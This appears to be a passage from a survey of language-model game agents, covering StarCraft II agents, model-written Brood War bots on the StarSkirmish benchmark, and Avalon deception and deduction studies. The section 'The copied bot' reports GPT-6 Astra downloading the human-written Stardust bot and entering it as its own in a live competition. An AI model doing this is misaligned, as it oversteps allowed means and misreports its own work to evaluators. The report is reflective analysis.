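The four wins cost an average of $3.71 each, 96% of it for GPT-6. The loss came at level 8, where the opponent had a cheat that let it see through the fog of war. Five minutes in, JEV-Star's army was worth 900 in resources and its opponent's 1,525, and the agent never ordered an attack. Other programs built with language models have won at level 8. HIMA won most of its Protoss-versus-Zerg games there, and a bot written by OpenAI's Astra won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels, according to *Compiled Agency* (2026).

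Ma and colleagues acknowledge that five games are too few to estimate JEV-Star's win rate reliably. Its two wins in two games at level 7 are compatible with a true win rate as low as 34%. The games also used a single map and an unusual start with eight workers.

They also acknowledge that they haven't isolated the planner's contribution. The version without GPT-6 played only one game, against a different opponent. Before testing the full system, the researchers also improved the option descriptions and the code that executes the options. For example, Jev alone ordered 17 Sentries, a Protoss support unit, but the later version never gave it the option to build them. They propose running the same code under the same conditions with the planner on and off, then testing resource reservation and the commitment to attacks separately.

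Another useful test would replace GPT-6 with a fixed plan. In all four wins, the agent ordered a second base between 2:39 and 2:57 and a Robotics Facility, which produces stronger ground units, between 3:31 and 4:01. A short list of instructions could produce such a regular opening at no cost. The games differed more later, when the agent used Colossi (large walking machines) in two and High Templars (spellcasters) in one. But it never researched Psionic Storm, the High Templars' area attack, so not all of this variety was useful. If a fixed plan also beat level 7, the reservation rule would deserve more credit than GPT-6's strategic judgment.

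### When the model controls the units

Code controls most of the combat in these systems, and results get much worse when a model has to do it. In LLM-PySC2, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play full games with different amounts of help. The table shows its win rate over 12 games per level.

| What the model controls | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy only | 100 | 100 | 92 | 50 | 42 |
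| Strategy and individual units | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategy and the placement of buildings | 75 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Li and colleagues report that the agent developed its economy and army equally well in the first two versions. The fall from 92% to 0% at level 3 therefore comes from how it commanded its units. In the third version, the model often put buildings in dangerous or impossible places.

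In further tests on small battles without an economy, models from 2024 often left long-range units standing still while enemies attacked them up close, and sometimes mistook friendly units for enemies. When several copies of a model commanded different groups, they tended to accept one another's messages even when these were wrong. Results varied a lot between tasks. For example, GPT-4o succeeded every time at one task that required special abilities and never at another.

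JEV-Star's battle tests show that some of these problems remain in newer systems. On 35 small battle maps, Jev chose an action for every unit, and the game paused until it answered. In one version, GPT-6 also wrote a battle plan for each map, which the agent reused for three battles. Jev won three of 105 battles without the plans and seven with them.

The extra four wins could be luck, but the agent fought better. The average share of enemy units it destroyed rose from 17% to 38%, improving on 25 maps and declining on three. Better code may account for some of this, since the two versions differed in the same ways as in the full games.

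Jev's timing was still poor. A unit can't do damage while its weapon reloads, so a long-range unit can use that time to step away from a nearby enemy. Jev had this choice 930 times, but it kept attacking in 794 cases and moved to a safer distance in only 63.

Jev also coordinated units poorly because it chose for each one separately. The game rejected 500 healing orders because another healer had already targeted the same unit. GPT-6 could plan for the infantry to protect the tanks, but its plan couldn't specify which medic should heal which soldier in the next half second. Ordinary code or a trained network is better suited to that job.

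### StarCraft II in the Orak contest

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on 12 video games. In StarCraft II, the models chose from 72 actions and had to beat a built-in bot. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro won all their games, while GPT-5 won 25% and three human novices won 33%. The eight smaller open-weight models won none.

These percentages are less precise than they look. The published spreads match four games per model and one per novice, so GPT-5's result means one win in four, which is too few games to show that it plays worse than GPT-4o.

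The test of prompting methods has the same problem, with only four games per method. GPT-4o won 50% of its games when it answered directly, 0% when it first reflected on its last action, 50% when it first made a plan, and 100% when it did both. Reflection appeared to hurt on its own but help alongside planning, which would be striking if the samples were large, but with so few games it only justifies further testing.

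In the Orak Game Agent Challenge, a contest based on the benchmark, 117 teams entered agents that played StarCraft II, Super Mario, Pokémon Red and 2048. To try to ensure that language models did the playing, the organizers banned new high-level actions and gave an agent no points in any game where it hardly used its model.

According to AIcrowd's *Final Results & Winner Announcement*, emaeon won the track with no limit on model size and got a full score in StarCraft II. Of the other five prizewinning teams, three scored 0.333 and two scored zero. These results show that an agent could beat the contest's built-in opponents even with a restricted harness, but most prizewinners couldn't do so reliably.

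### From the built-in AI to human opponents

The four main agents divide the work differently, and only two include a part trained on StarCraft. The last column gives wins at level 7, the highest level at which the game's built-in AI doesn't cheat.

| Agent | Prompted part | Part trained on the game | Wins at level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIMA | GPT-4o-mini, which combines proposals | Three imitators of professionals | 41 of 50 |
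| StarWM-Agent | Qwen3 32B, which proposes and revises actions | World model | 10 of 20 |
| EpicStar | GPT models, which fill gaps in remembered games | None | Not tested |
| JEV-Star | GPT-6, which plans, and Jev, which picks actions | None | 2 of 2 |

Prompted agents had beaten level 7 before JEV-Star, but JEV-Star stands out for doing so in real time. Ahn and colleagues list a 25% win rate at that level for HEP, an earlier agent that relies on expert advice in its prompts.

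Results are hard to compare between papers, partly because the names of the difficulty levels vary. Zhang and colleagues call level 7 "VeryHard", while Wu and Hu use that name for level 6. In *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025), an agent based on Qwen2.5 7B without fine-tuning won 70% of 20 games at "Harder" and 85% of 20 games at "VeryHard". It is unclear which numbered levels these are. The higher win rate against the stronger opponent also suggests that the results are very noisy.

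Translating these levels into human skill is harder still. Wu and Hu's rough table places level 5 in the middle of the Silver league, level 7 at the bottom of Gold, and level 10 at the bottom of Platinum, the fourth of seven leagues. If this is about right, an agent could beat the built-in AI at every level and still be far weaker than the Grandmasters whom AlphaStar matched.

In their tests of Adaptive Command, Ma and colleagues had 12 people each play three unaided games against the level 6 AI. The four novices lost all 12 of their games, the four intermediate players won seven, and the four experts, who had all reached Grandmaster, won all 12. These results suggest that level 6 is too hard for beginners but easy for top players.

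The same people also played three games each with Adaptive Command, in which players discuss strategy aloud with a prompted language model and a behavior tree carries out the changes they approve. With this help, the novices won five of 12 games and the intermediate players nine. But the behavior tree automates part of the game, which could help a beginner even without good advice, and the researchers did not test the tree without the language model. The experts had no room to improve and found the system less helpful than the others did.

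In that study, the language model was on the players' side. There appears to be no published StarCraft II match between a prompted agent and a ranked human. The closest is the drawn series between TextStarCraft II's agent and a Gold player, but that agent ran on a fine-tuned model. JEV-Star is a good candidate for such a match because it already plays in real time. At its average cost, 20 games against one opponent would come to about $75.

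## Language models that write StarCraft bots instead of playing

JEV-Star copes with a slow model by letting a faster one act between its plans. Another solution is to have a language model write a program before the match. The program then plays at full speed without any language model. OpenAI's Astra wrote a StarCraft II bot this way, and it beat the built-in AI almost every time.

StarCraft: Brood War, a 1998 expansion of StarCraft, offers tougher opponents. *Performance Evaluation Gaps in a Real-Time Strategy Game Between Human and AI* (Kim, 2018) dates research on bots for the game to 2010, when an interface called BWAPI first let outside programs read the game's state and give orders. Programmers have been improving their bots and entering them in tournaments since.

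Researchers had already tested the idea in other games. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), language models edited their programs in each round, and the programs then played each other. *CodeClash* ran more than 1,600 tournaments in six games and found that the top models lost every round against expert human programmers. In *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies*, a model keeps adding new bots to a population of competitors, a method closer to AlphaStar's league.

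LLM Skirmish (2026) applied this kind of test to real-time strategy. Its developer found it odd that models could write whole software projects in one attempt but got stuck in Mt. Moon, an early cave in Pokémon Red.

### Playing Brood War by live commands

The same contrast appears when models play Brood War directly. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had coding agents command armies live in 171 matches against one another. Astra, at its highest listed effort setting ("xhigh"), won all 18 of its games at an average cost of $10.54 per game. Yet Swerdlow judged that no agent played above a beginner's level, and that a beginner who rushed the enemy base with Photon Cannons (defensive towers) would have beaten all of them.

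Astra took 12.6 actions per minute in those games, or about one every five seconds. Brood War runs at 24 frames per second, and a bot can give orders on every frame. Some agents sent a single worker to harass the enemy base. This worked surprisingly well because the opposing model often spent dozens of seconds reasoning about the worker and did nothing else. In one 43-minute game, Grok 4.6 wrote 11,138 tokens of reasoning, issued six batches of commands and never produced a combat unit.

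### One hour to write a bot

StarSkirmish, a benchmark by the developer Kai McPheeters, gives each model one hour to write a Brood War bot in C++. McPheeters published the first results on September 26 in *StarSkirmish Bench* (2026). The current version, described in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), followed on October 15.

The model starts with a skeleton bot that can only mine. It also gets the source code of three simple demo bots and two standard libraries, one that analyzes maps and one that simulates combat. Its tools compile the bot, run practice games and show what happened in them, including the bot's log.

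The transcript of a lost practice game might show that six enemy soldiers arrived when the bot had only two. The model could respond by having the bot build a second Gateway, the building that trains soldiers, before expanding its economy. The model would then compile the new version and play another batch of games. When the hour ends, the harness takes whatever is in the bot's folder, so the model has to avoid leaving the program half-edited.

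The 13 practice opponents are divided into five tiers. The lowest tier has the three demo bots, and the next two tiers each have three mid-ranked human-written bots. BananaBrain and Locutus make up the fourth tier, and Stardust and PurpleWave make up the top one.

Both sides always play Protoss, so the model never has to prepare for the other races. Each game uses one of three two-player maps. If both sides still have buildings after 60 minutes, the side with more kills and destroyed buildings wins.

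### From Elo to plain win rates

Each model gets five separate one-hour runs, which produce five bots. In the October version, each bot plays each of the 13 opponents 18 times, for 234 games per bot and 1,170 per model. The model's score is the average percentage of games won.

In September, the model-written bots also played one another, and McPheeters fitted Elo ratings to all the games at once. If $G(R)$ is the expected win rate of a bot rated $R$, averaged over nine human-written bots and the three demo bots, the score was

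$$100\cdot\frac{G(R)-G(R_{\text{demo}})}{G(R_{\text{Stardust}})-G(R_{\text{demo}})},$$

where $R_{\text{demo}}$ is the rating of the weakest demo bot. That bot scored 0 and Stardust scored 100.

Suppose the weakest demo bot has an average win rate of 10%, Stardust 90% and a model's bots 30%. The September formula gives the model a score of $100 \times 20/80 = 25$, while the October score is 30. A score of 100 now means winning every game rather than playing as well as Stardust. The new method also lets McPheeters add a model without replaying the other models' games or changing their ratings.

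Other changes also make the two sets of results hard to compare. McPheeters added PurpleWave to the opponents and replaced the common harness with each company's own coding agent, usually at its highest reasoning setting. Any of these changes might explain why Claude Opus 5.5 was level with GPT-6 Astra in September but clearly behind it in October.

### The October results

GPT-6 Astra came first among nine models, and GPT-6.1 Sol came second at just over a tenth of Astra's cost per run. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with scores between 37 and 39. Their order means little, since Gemini's best and worst bots were 18 points apart, compared with 9 points for Astra's and 8 for Opus's.

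These scores include games against the demo bots, which make up three of the 13 opponents. A bot that beat all three every time and won no other games would score 23. A bot that scored 38 could therefore have won as few as 19% of its games against the human-written bots.

Astra's bots won 7% of their games against the three strongest opponents, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. That is about 19 wins in 270 games, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 11% if the games are independent. It corresponds to an Elo deficit of about 450 points.

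The time limit explains some of this gap. Astra had an hour for each bot, whereas *Stardust*'s code repository has 2,123 commits. McPheeters accepts that the limit matters but points out that real bot tournaments have much harder conditions than three two-player maps.

### How good the best human-written bots are

The three bots are strong compared with other StarCraft bots. In the 2023 tournament at AIIDE, a conference on AI in games, BananaBrain came first and Stardust second, according to *AIIDE 2023 map tables by bot*.

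Their strength against people is less certain. Tyson (2017) reports in *Humans still reign supreme in StarCraft gaming* that the professional Song Byung-gu beat four bots 4–0 in Seoul in a total of 27 minutes of play, even though the bots were not limited to human speed. Two years later, the organizers of the IEEE CoG bot competition still considered the best humans stronger than bots at real-time strategy games.

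Stardust dates from 2020, so neither source covers it. None of the three bots appears to have played a formal match against a professional since then. AlphaStar's Grandmaster rating doesn't show how they would do in one either, because AlphaStar is a trained network that plays StarCraft II.

Astra's bots are therefore much weaker than programs that may be weaker than professionals. Astra's bots might still beat many casual players, but StarSkirmish includes no human opponents, so its scores can't be converted into a human rank.

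### Practicing against stronger opponents

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon started playing them early in the hour, when their own bots were still losing. Three lower-scoring models, Muse Wonder Full, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, rarely or never played them.

This makes sense, since a bot that already beats the demo bots has little more to learn from them. But a better programmer might also choose harder practice, which would make the practice partly a result of skill rather than a cause of it. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 while practicing almost entirely against weaker bots. McPheeters could separate the two explanations by giving the same model different practice opponents in different runs.

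The practice opponents are also the opponents in the final test, so a model can tune its bot to Stardust's play without making it better at Brood War in general. Reserving a few human-written bots for the final test would show how much of the skill carries over to unfamiliar opponents.

McPheeters also compared the ranking with other benchmarks. In October, its correlation with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad measure of model ability, was only 0.26. With nine models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The ranking still agreed with a test of olympiad programming problems in C++, which is closer to the StarSkirmish task.

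### The copied bot

On October 2, in a live StarSkirmish competition separate from the one-hour benchmark, GPT-6 Astra downloaded a copy of Stardust and entered it in place of its own bot. Kotzer (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* that Astra had struggled for a day against other bots, including the human-written Pluto. McPheeters restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue.

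After that, Astra's bot beat every high-level bot except Pluto, according to Europa Press' *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026). By October 4, McPheeters was asking on social media whether Astra could avoid going 0–1000, and two hours later posted that it could not. The opponent was presumably Pluto, though Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026), which quotes the posts, doesn't name it.

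The wins after the restoration suggest that Astra can write a much better bot in days than in an hour, but the evidence is weak because the reports give no win rates. Restoring the code also may not have removed what the model learned from Stardust, which could remain in its notes or the text of its session.

Copying was a problem in bot tournaments before language models entered them. Stardust's license forbids entering modified copies in StarCraft competitions without the author's written consent. The author added this condition after many barely altered copies of an earlier bot, Locutus, were entered in tournaments in 2018.

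McPheeters turned off web access for the October runs, so the incident does not directly undermine those scores. But Stardust's code is public, and a model may have seen it in training and may reproduce parts of it without downloading anything. A win rate measures how well a program plays, regardless of where its ideas came from. Comparing the finished bots with published ones would help show how much of their code is new.

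### What a finished program gives up

Writing the bot in advance avoids the delay and cost of asking a model for each move. A StarSkirmish bot plays 234 games, which would cost about $2,500 at Astra's average in Swerdlow's live matches. A finished bot needs only ordinary computing power, however many games it plays.

The drawback is that nobody can correct the plan during the match. If a bot never met Dark Templar (invisible Protoss soldiers) in its practice games and the model wrote no rule for detecting them, the bot may lose its whole army to a few of them, then do the same in the next game. A language model playing live would probably identify the threat, but it might respond too late.

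A bot can still plan in a limited way. For example, it can use the combat simulator to estimate whether it would win a fight, and retreat if not. But it can only choose between responses that its author put into the code.

Some contests let the model revise its program between games. LLM Skirmish allows changes between the five rounds of a tournament, so the model can correct a mistake before the next round. Such revision works against an opponent the model meets repeatedly, but it can't help in the game where something unexpected first happens. Junik Bae's scripts for Pokémon Emerald had an easier task, because the course stayed the same between attempts.

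A combined system could have the model-written bot control the units while a model occasionally reviews the match and changes the bot's strategy. Swerdlow's matches hint that such occasional guidance might help. OpenAI's agents often sent soldiers into battle one at a time when left alone, but they planned their attacks much better when Swerdlow gave them some direction.

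## Avalon: prompted agents that talk, vote and deduce

Talking is a large part of Avalon, a board game by Don Eskridge, because players have to persuade others who suspect them of lying. In Pokémon and StarCraft, a language model's text only has to lead to an action. Five research groups published studies of language models and Avalon in 2023, mostly using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### The rules, with five players

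Five to ten people can play Avalon. With five, three players are good and two are evil, and everyone's role is secret. This is an invented game:

| Player | Role | Side | Knows at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi | Merlin | Good | Uma and Viktor are evil |
| Sofia | Servant | Good | Only her own role |
| Tom | Servant | Good | Only his own role |
| Uma | Assassin | Evil | Viktor is evil |
| Viktor | Minion | Evil | Uma is evil |

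The players attempt up to five quests, with teams of two, three, two, three and three. For each quest, a leader proposes a team, the players discuss it, and everyone votes openly. If a majority approves, the team goes on the quest. If not, the next player becomes leader and proposes a team. After four rejections in a row, the fifth proposal goes through without a vote.

Each member of the team then secretly plays a success card or a fail card. Good players have to play success, while evil players can play either card. A single fail card makes the quest fail. Everyone learns how many fail cards there were, but not who played them.

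Evil wins if three quests fail. If three succeed, the Assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is, and evil still wins if the guess is right.

Suppose Sofia leads first and picks herself and Uma. Ravi votes against the team, the other four approve it, and the quest fails with one fail card. Sofia didn't play it, so she knows Uma is evil. For her, the quest cuts the number of possible evil pairs from six to three. Tom can rule out only one pair, Ravi and Viktor. When Sofia and Uma accuse each other, he can't tell from the cards which of them is lying.

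Ravi can. If he firmly takes Sofia's side, Tom may believe him and keep Uma off later teams. But Ravi was also the only player to vote against the team that failed, and Uma may remember both when she has to guess who Merlin is.

### Planning what to say

A search program has to predict what each move will do. PokéChamp's harness could calculate the damage from an attack, but no formula gives the effect of an accusation, which depends on what the listeners already believe and why they think the speaker is making it. All discussion is public, so anything Ravi says to persuade Tom also gives Uma a clue.

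Let $q$ be the chance that three quests succeed and $d$ the chance that the Assassin then finds Merlin. The good side wins with probability

$$q(1-d).$$

Merlin's behavior affects both numbers, as in this invented example:

| What Merlin does | Three quests succeed | Assassin finds Merlin | Good wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no help | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Drops hints | 60% | 40% | 36% |
| Names the evil players | 90% | 90% | 9% |

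Merlin does best by hinting, and how much to hint depends on how closely the Assassin is listening. Servants can help by pretending to have secret knowledge, so that the Assassin suspects them instead.

Evil players have a similar problem. Playing a fail card brings them closer to winning but puts everyone on the team under suspicion. An evil player who lets an early quest succeed may earn enough trust to join the team for a later, more important quest and make it fail.

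### GPT-3.5 among scripted bots

*AVALONBENCH* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) tested a ReAct-style agent in five-player games with scripted bots in all the other roles. The prompt gave the model the rules, its role, a summary of the game and the latest discussion. A second model converted its reply into a legal action.

The scripted Servant reasons as Sofia did. It lists every possible pair of evil players, crosses out those that the quest results rule out, and approves only the teams most likely to be all good. It ignores votes and conversation. A language model wrote the bots' lines in the discussion, but these lines didn't affect what the bots did, so the agent could learn from the conversation but couldn't persuade anyone.

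| Who plays one of the Servants | Good side's wins | Other players' sides judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | 38.2% | 71.8% |
| GPT-3.5, no discussion | 11.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-3.5, with discussion | 22.2% | 76.0% |

Light and colleagues describe a clear gap between GPT-3.5 and the bot, but their evidence for it is good only in games without discussion. With discussion, GPT-3.5 won 22.2% of its games. They ran about 30 games per setting with GPT-3.5, so this result is compatible with a true win rate of 11% to 40%, a range that includes the bot's.

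When players could discuss, GPT-3.5 identified the other players' sides slightly more accurately than the bot did, but it did not win more often. The researchers conclude that it could work out who was evil but couldn't use this to make good decisions. This resembles GPT-4o's knowing-doing gap in NetHack.

GPT-3.5 did better as the Assassin. With discussion, its side won 66.7% of games, always by identifying Merlin. A random guess identifies Merlin a third of the time, and without discussion GPT-3.5 was right in only 8% of its attempts. Discussion probably helped because the lines a language model wrote for Merlin gave the role away, which the researchers also suspect.

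GPT-3.5 then played all five roles in 60 games, and evil won 50 of them. The good side completed three quests in 31 games, but the Assassin found Merlin in 21 of those. Evil players often exposed themselves too. In one discussion, the Assassin recommended another player for being dedicated to the cause of evil, but that player was a Servant and refused.

### Identifying roles in human games

In *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon*, Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) tested deduction separately from play. They recorded 20 text-chat games among people who knew the rules, with 2,384 messages in all. Each game had six players and included two extra roles, Percival and Morgana. Percival, who is good, learns which two players are Merlin and Morgana but not which is which. Morgana is evil and tries to pass for Merlin.

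Language models and people read six of these games as outside observers and assigned a role to each player. The table shows how well they identified the evil players, measured by F1 score, which combines the share of suspects who are evil with the share of evil players who are suspected. For a reader who names exactly two suspects per game, F1 is the share of those suspects who are evil.

| Reader | Information | F1 for evil players |
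|---|---|---|
| People | Everything | 0.72 |
| GPT-4 | Everything | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | Messages only | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 | Votes and quest results only | 0.33 |
| Random guessing | – | 0.34 |

There were 12 evil players in the six games, so GPT-4's best score is equivalent to finding seven of them, while people found between eight and nine. The difference is small and comes from only six games. More surprisingly, GPT-4 did no better than chance when it had only the votes and results, which contain the game's most reliable evidence.

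The models also tried to find Merlin from the evil side's point of view, knowing who the evil players were. With all the information, GPT-4's final answer was wrong in all six games, while the human players were right in half. Training GPT-3.5 on the other 14 games lowered its score for spotting evil players from 0.47 to 0.41.

### Deducing roles by writing code

A model that reasons badly in ordinary language about votes and results may do better by writing a program. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation on the Fly*, tried this with GPT-4 in seven-player games (four good, three evil). They wanted to know whether an agent could choose good teammates without knowing them or agreeing on a strategy in advance.

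The CodeAct agent first retrieves facts from earlier rounds, such as who went on each quest and whether it failed. The model then writes Python code to pick the players most likely to be good. An interpreter runs the code, and the model fixes the code if it produces an error.

| Method, with GPT-4 in every role | Games won by good | Good leaders' teams that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.0% | 63.4% |
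| Chain-of-thought | 53.3% | 70.7% |
| CodeAct | 63.3% | 83.0% |

Each row comes from 30 games, so CodeAct won only three more games than chain-of-thought, which could easily be luck. The teams' success rate is better evidence that the method helps, because each game includes several team choices.

The experiment's rules also made deduction easier than in the normal game. Evil players had to play a fail card whenever they went on a quest, so a successful quest in the first three rounds proved that everyone on the team was good. The win rates exclude the Assassin's guess, which removes Merlin's main difficulty.

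Even so, the longest example in the paper contains a mistake. The model correctly works out from the results of earlier quests that players 2, 3, 4 and 7 are good and players 1 and 5 are evil. Since there are three evil players, player 6 must be the third. The model instead writes a comment that two evil players have already been found, so player 6 must be good. Its final team includes player 6 and leaves out player 7.

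The interpreter could not catch this because the code ran without an error. The model had reached its conclusions in ordinary language and then written them as Python. A program that checked all 35 possible sets of three evil players would have found the only one that fits. The scripted Servant in AvalonBench runs this kind of check every time.

Discussion hardly helped GPT-4 in these games. The good side won 15 of 30 with discussion and 14 without. Shi and colleagues observed that the agents relied mostly on the last round and sometimes contradicted earlier events. In one discussion, an agent said player 6 had not been on a quest recently, although player 6 had been on the previous one.

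### A modular agent that reveals too much

*LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) divides each turn into several prompts, in which GPT-3.5 summarizes the game so far, analyzes the other players, updates its plan, chooses an action and writes a reply. After each game, it suggests improvements to its strategy for the role it played and notes what the other players did, and these notes go into later prompts.

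In six-player games against an agent adapted from Werewolf, a similar party game, this agent won nine of ten as the good side and all ten as evil. The researchers then removed one part at a time. These are the wins in 20 games, ten on each side:

| Version | Wins |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 19 |
| Without planning | 18 |
| Without the action step | 18 |
| Without analysis | 12 |
| Without learning from earlier games | 11 |

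The last two drops are large enough that they are unlikely to be luck, so analyzing the other players and keeping notes between games probably helped. Planning and the separate action step made no clear difference.

However, the opponent was weak. When it played evil, it used a fail card only 36.5% of the time (compared with 84% for the new agent), so it would probably have struggled to make three quests fail.

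Lan and colleagues focused mainly on social behavior, which they used ChatGPT to classify from the game logs. Agents playing Merlin often confronted evil players, while Servants, who start without knowing anyone else's role, mostly avoided confrontation. In the first round, Morgana claimed a false role in 10% of games and the Assassin in 15%, although their initial strategies did not include this.

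Good players tended to reveal their roles immediately, and the researchers judged that Merlin and Percival shared far too much of what they knew. A competent Assassin would have used this to identify Merlin, but the good side still won nine games out of ten, so its opponents evidently failed to use what they were told.

### ReCon: imagining how others will hear a statement

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *Avalon's Game of Thoughts*. They had seen an agent playing Merlin announce its role while objecting to a team, even though the prompt warned against revealing it. An agent playing a Servant accepted the Assassin's argument that a team should include an evil player for balance.

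Their method, Recursive Contemplation or ReCon, gives the model a private draft and a chance to revise it. Write $H$ for the discussion so far, $I$ for what the player secretly knows and $G$ for the player's earlier guesses about roles. In simplified notation, each turn has four steps:

$$G' \sim \text{Guess}(H,I,G), \qquad (T,S) \sim \text{Draft}(H,I,G'),$$

$$O \sim \text{Imagine}(S,H,I), \qquad (T',S') \sim \text{Revise}(T,S,O,H,I).$$

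$T$ is a private thought, $S$ is a draft statement and $O$ is the model's prediction of how the other roles would react to that draft. The other players see only the revised statement, $S'$.

One of the paper's game logs starts with player 1, who is Morgana, proposing a team of herself and player 3, who is Percival. Player 2, who is Merlin, speaks next. The log shows only what the players said aloud, so the first three steps here are invented:

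1. **Guess.** Players 1 and 5 are certainly evil. The other three are good, but their exact roles are unknown.
2. **Draft.** The private thought is that the team must not go, because player 1 is on it. The draft statement is that player 1 is evil and everyone should vote no.
3. **Imagine.** The Servants might follow this advice. Percival would realize that player 2 is Merlin, but so would the Assassin, who could then win the game for evil even if three quests succeeded.
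4. **Revise.** Player 2 says that caution is important this early and suggests a team of players who have raised no concerns.

The final statement is close to what Merlin said in the log. In it, Merlin opposes the team for a reason any good player might give. The players rejected the proposal.

The good side won 83.3% of its games with ReCon, compared with 15.0% with GPT-3.5 using chain-of-thought. ReCon used GPT-3.5 for the drafts and GPT-4 for the revisions. GPT-4 using chain-of-thought won 40.0%, so the stronger model explains only part of the gain.

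In all those games, the evil side used plain chain-of-thought. Evil players were also prompted to play a fail card by default, even at the risk of exposure, which made them easier to identify. ReCon gave a large advantage over players without it, but when both sides used it, the good side won only 19.4% of games, hardly more than the 15.0% it won when both sides used chain-of-thought.

The agents also missed simple deductions. In one game, Percival knew that two players were Merlin and Morgana, but not which was which. One of them then proposed a team containing both. The proposer had to be Morgana, since Merlin would know that the other player was evil and would not choose her. The agent playing Percival didn't draw this conclusion, which Wang and colleagues say a skilled human would reach quickly.

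The agents' votes did not always match their words either. Later in the same log, Percival called a team of players 3 and 6 suitable, voted against it, and proposed the same team on the next turn. Human players would learn something about Percival's intentions from such a reversal, but here it was probably noise.

### Games among copies of GPT-5.1

The models of 2023 are long out of date. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), copies of GPT-5.1 played 188 games. GPT-5.1 is no longer current either, but unlike GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it can reason at length before answering.

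Win rates from such games are hard to interpret because the same model plays both sides. The good side's win rate shows whether the model is better at detecting lies or at telling them. If a new model improved equally at both, its win rate might not change. Evil won 48 of 60 games when the agents had no memory of earlier games and 40 of 60 when they did, but the difference could be luck. In the human games that Stepputtis and colleagues recorded, evil won 13 of 20.

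Evil players were more patient when they reasoned more, letting early quests succeed in nine of 12 five-player games at medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 at low effort. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Ellawela calls the behavior more sophisticated deception but does not show that it led to more wins.

How often the Assassin finds Merlin is one sign of how well Merlin hides. *InMind* (2025) reports on games among experienced human players, which can serve as a comparison.

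| Players | Merlin found | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (Light and colleagues) | 21 of 31 (68%) | 33% |
| People (Stepputtis and colleagues) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 25% |
| Experienced people (*InMind*) | 9 of 22 (41%) | 25% |
| GPT-5.1, low effort, with memory (Ellawela) | 5 of 25 (20%) | About 24% |

The GPT-5.1 figure combines games with five to ten players. At low reasoning effort, its Assassins did no better than random guessing, so Merlin seems to give the role away less openly than in 2023, though the Assassins may also have been bad at noticing clues. In the 12 games with more reasoning, the Assassins guessed correctly in nearly every attempt, but they made only seven or eight. Testing the same Assassin against Merlins of different strength would separate Merlin's skill at hiding from the Assassin's skill at guessing.

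Ellawela's agents also formed reputations. After each game they learned everyone's role and wrote notes about one another. The two agents with the most favorable notes after 20 games then joined 46% more quest teams than the two with the least favorable. All five agents were copies of one model, so the reputations didn't reflect any lasting difference in honesty or skill.

In their notes, the agents called the player named Bob straightforward 27 times after games he played as good and never after games he played as evil. They already knew his role when they wrote the notes, so this difference doesn't show that they could recognize his behavior when he was evil.

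### Which of the older failures remain

*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested deduction with current models. Its five-player version of Avalon has no Merlin or Assassin. Language models wrote the players' dialogue, following assigned tactics such as false accusations or selective use of evidence. The model under test read the game from a good player's position and had to name the two evil players.

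Claude Opus 5.5 named both correctly in 18 of 25 games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14. Random guessing would be right in about four. These models can deduce roles, but they failed in 28% to 44% of games. The sample is too small to rank them.

More structured prompting might raise these scores. To create example answers for training, Saad and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reason through each game round by round, using ReAct and ReCon, and had another model choose the better result. The chosen answers named both evil players in 93.2% of games. The comparison isn't exact, because the selection may have removed mistakes and the answers cover all 250 games in the collection.

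An 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 trained on such answers matched Claude Opus 5.5 on the 25 test games. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in actual play. Its trained 8-billion-parameter agent finished about 1% behind Gemini 3.1 Pro in Avalon against GPT-5.4 opponents. The paper also reports that untrained models had trouble keeping their beliefs about other players consistent from round to round, as GPT-4 did in 2023.

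Models also still make false statements of fact, at least in a related game. *QUACK* (2026) tested models in a game where a crew must find hidden impostors. GPT-5.5 won 81.1% of its games as the crew, yet 16.4% of its claims about locations were false and 12.1% of its accusations had no support. A team can win despite such errors, so the win rate doesn't measure them.

Ordinary code may still be better than language models at the logical deduction in Avalon. *CSP4SDG* (2025) found that, on recorded games, a language model alone identified roles less accurately than methods that explicitly apply the game's constraints.

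Few of these experiments had people play against the agents. One exception is *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025), in which each game had three people and three good-side agents. Its main agent tracks probabilities explicitly, but one condition used reasoning models without that tracking. Ranking a prompted agent among human players would require many more such games, with the agent playing both sides and changing partners often enough that its partners' skill doesn't decide the result.

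## Avalon: adding probability tracking and search to the language model

The prompted Avalon agents talked fluently but often missed simple deductions. DeepRole, a program from 2019, could neither speak nor read what others said, but it reasoned well enough about votes and quests to play competitively against people online. Since then, researchers have tried to combine these strengths by having a probability model or a search program do the deduction while a language model handles the conversation.

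### DeepRole: Avalon without conversation

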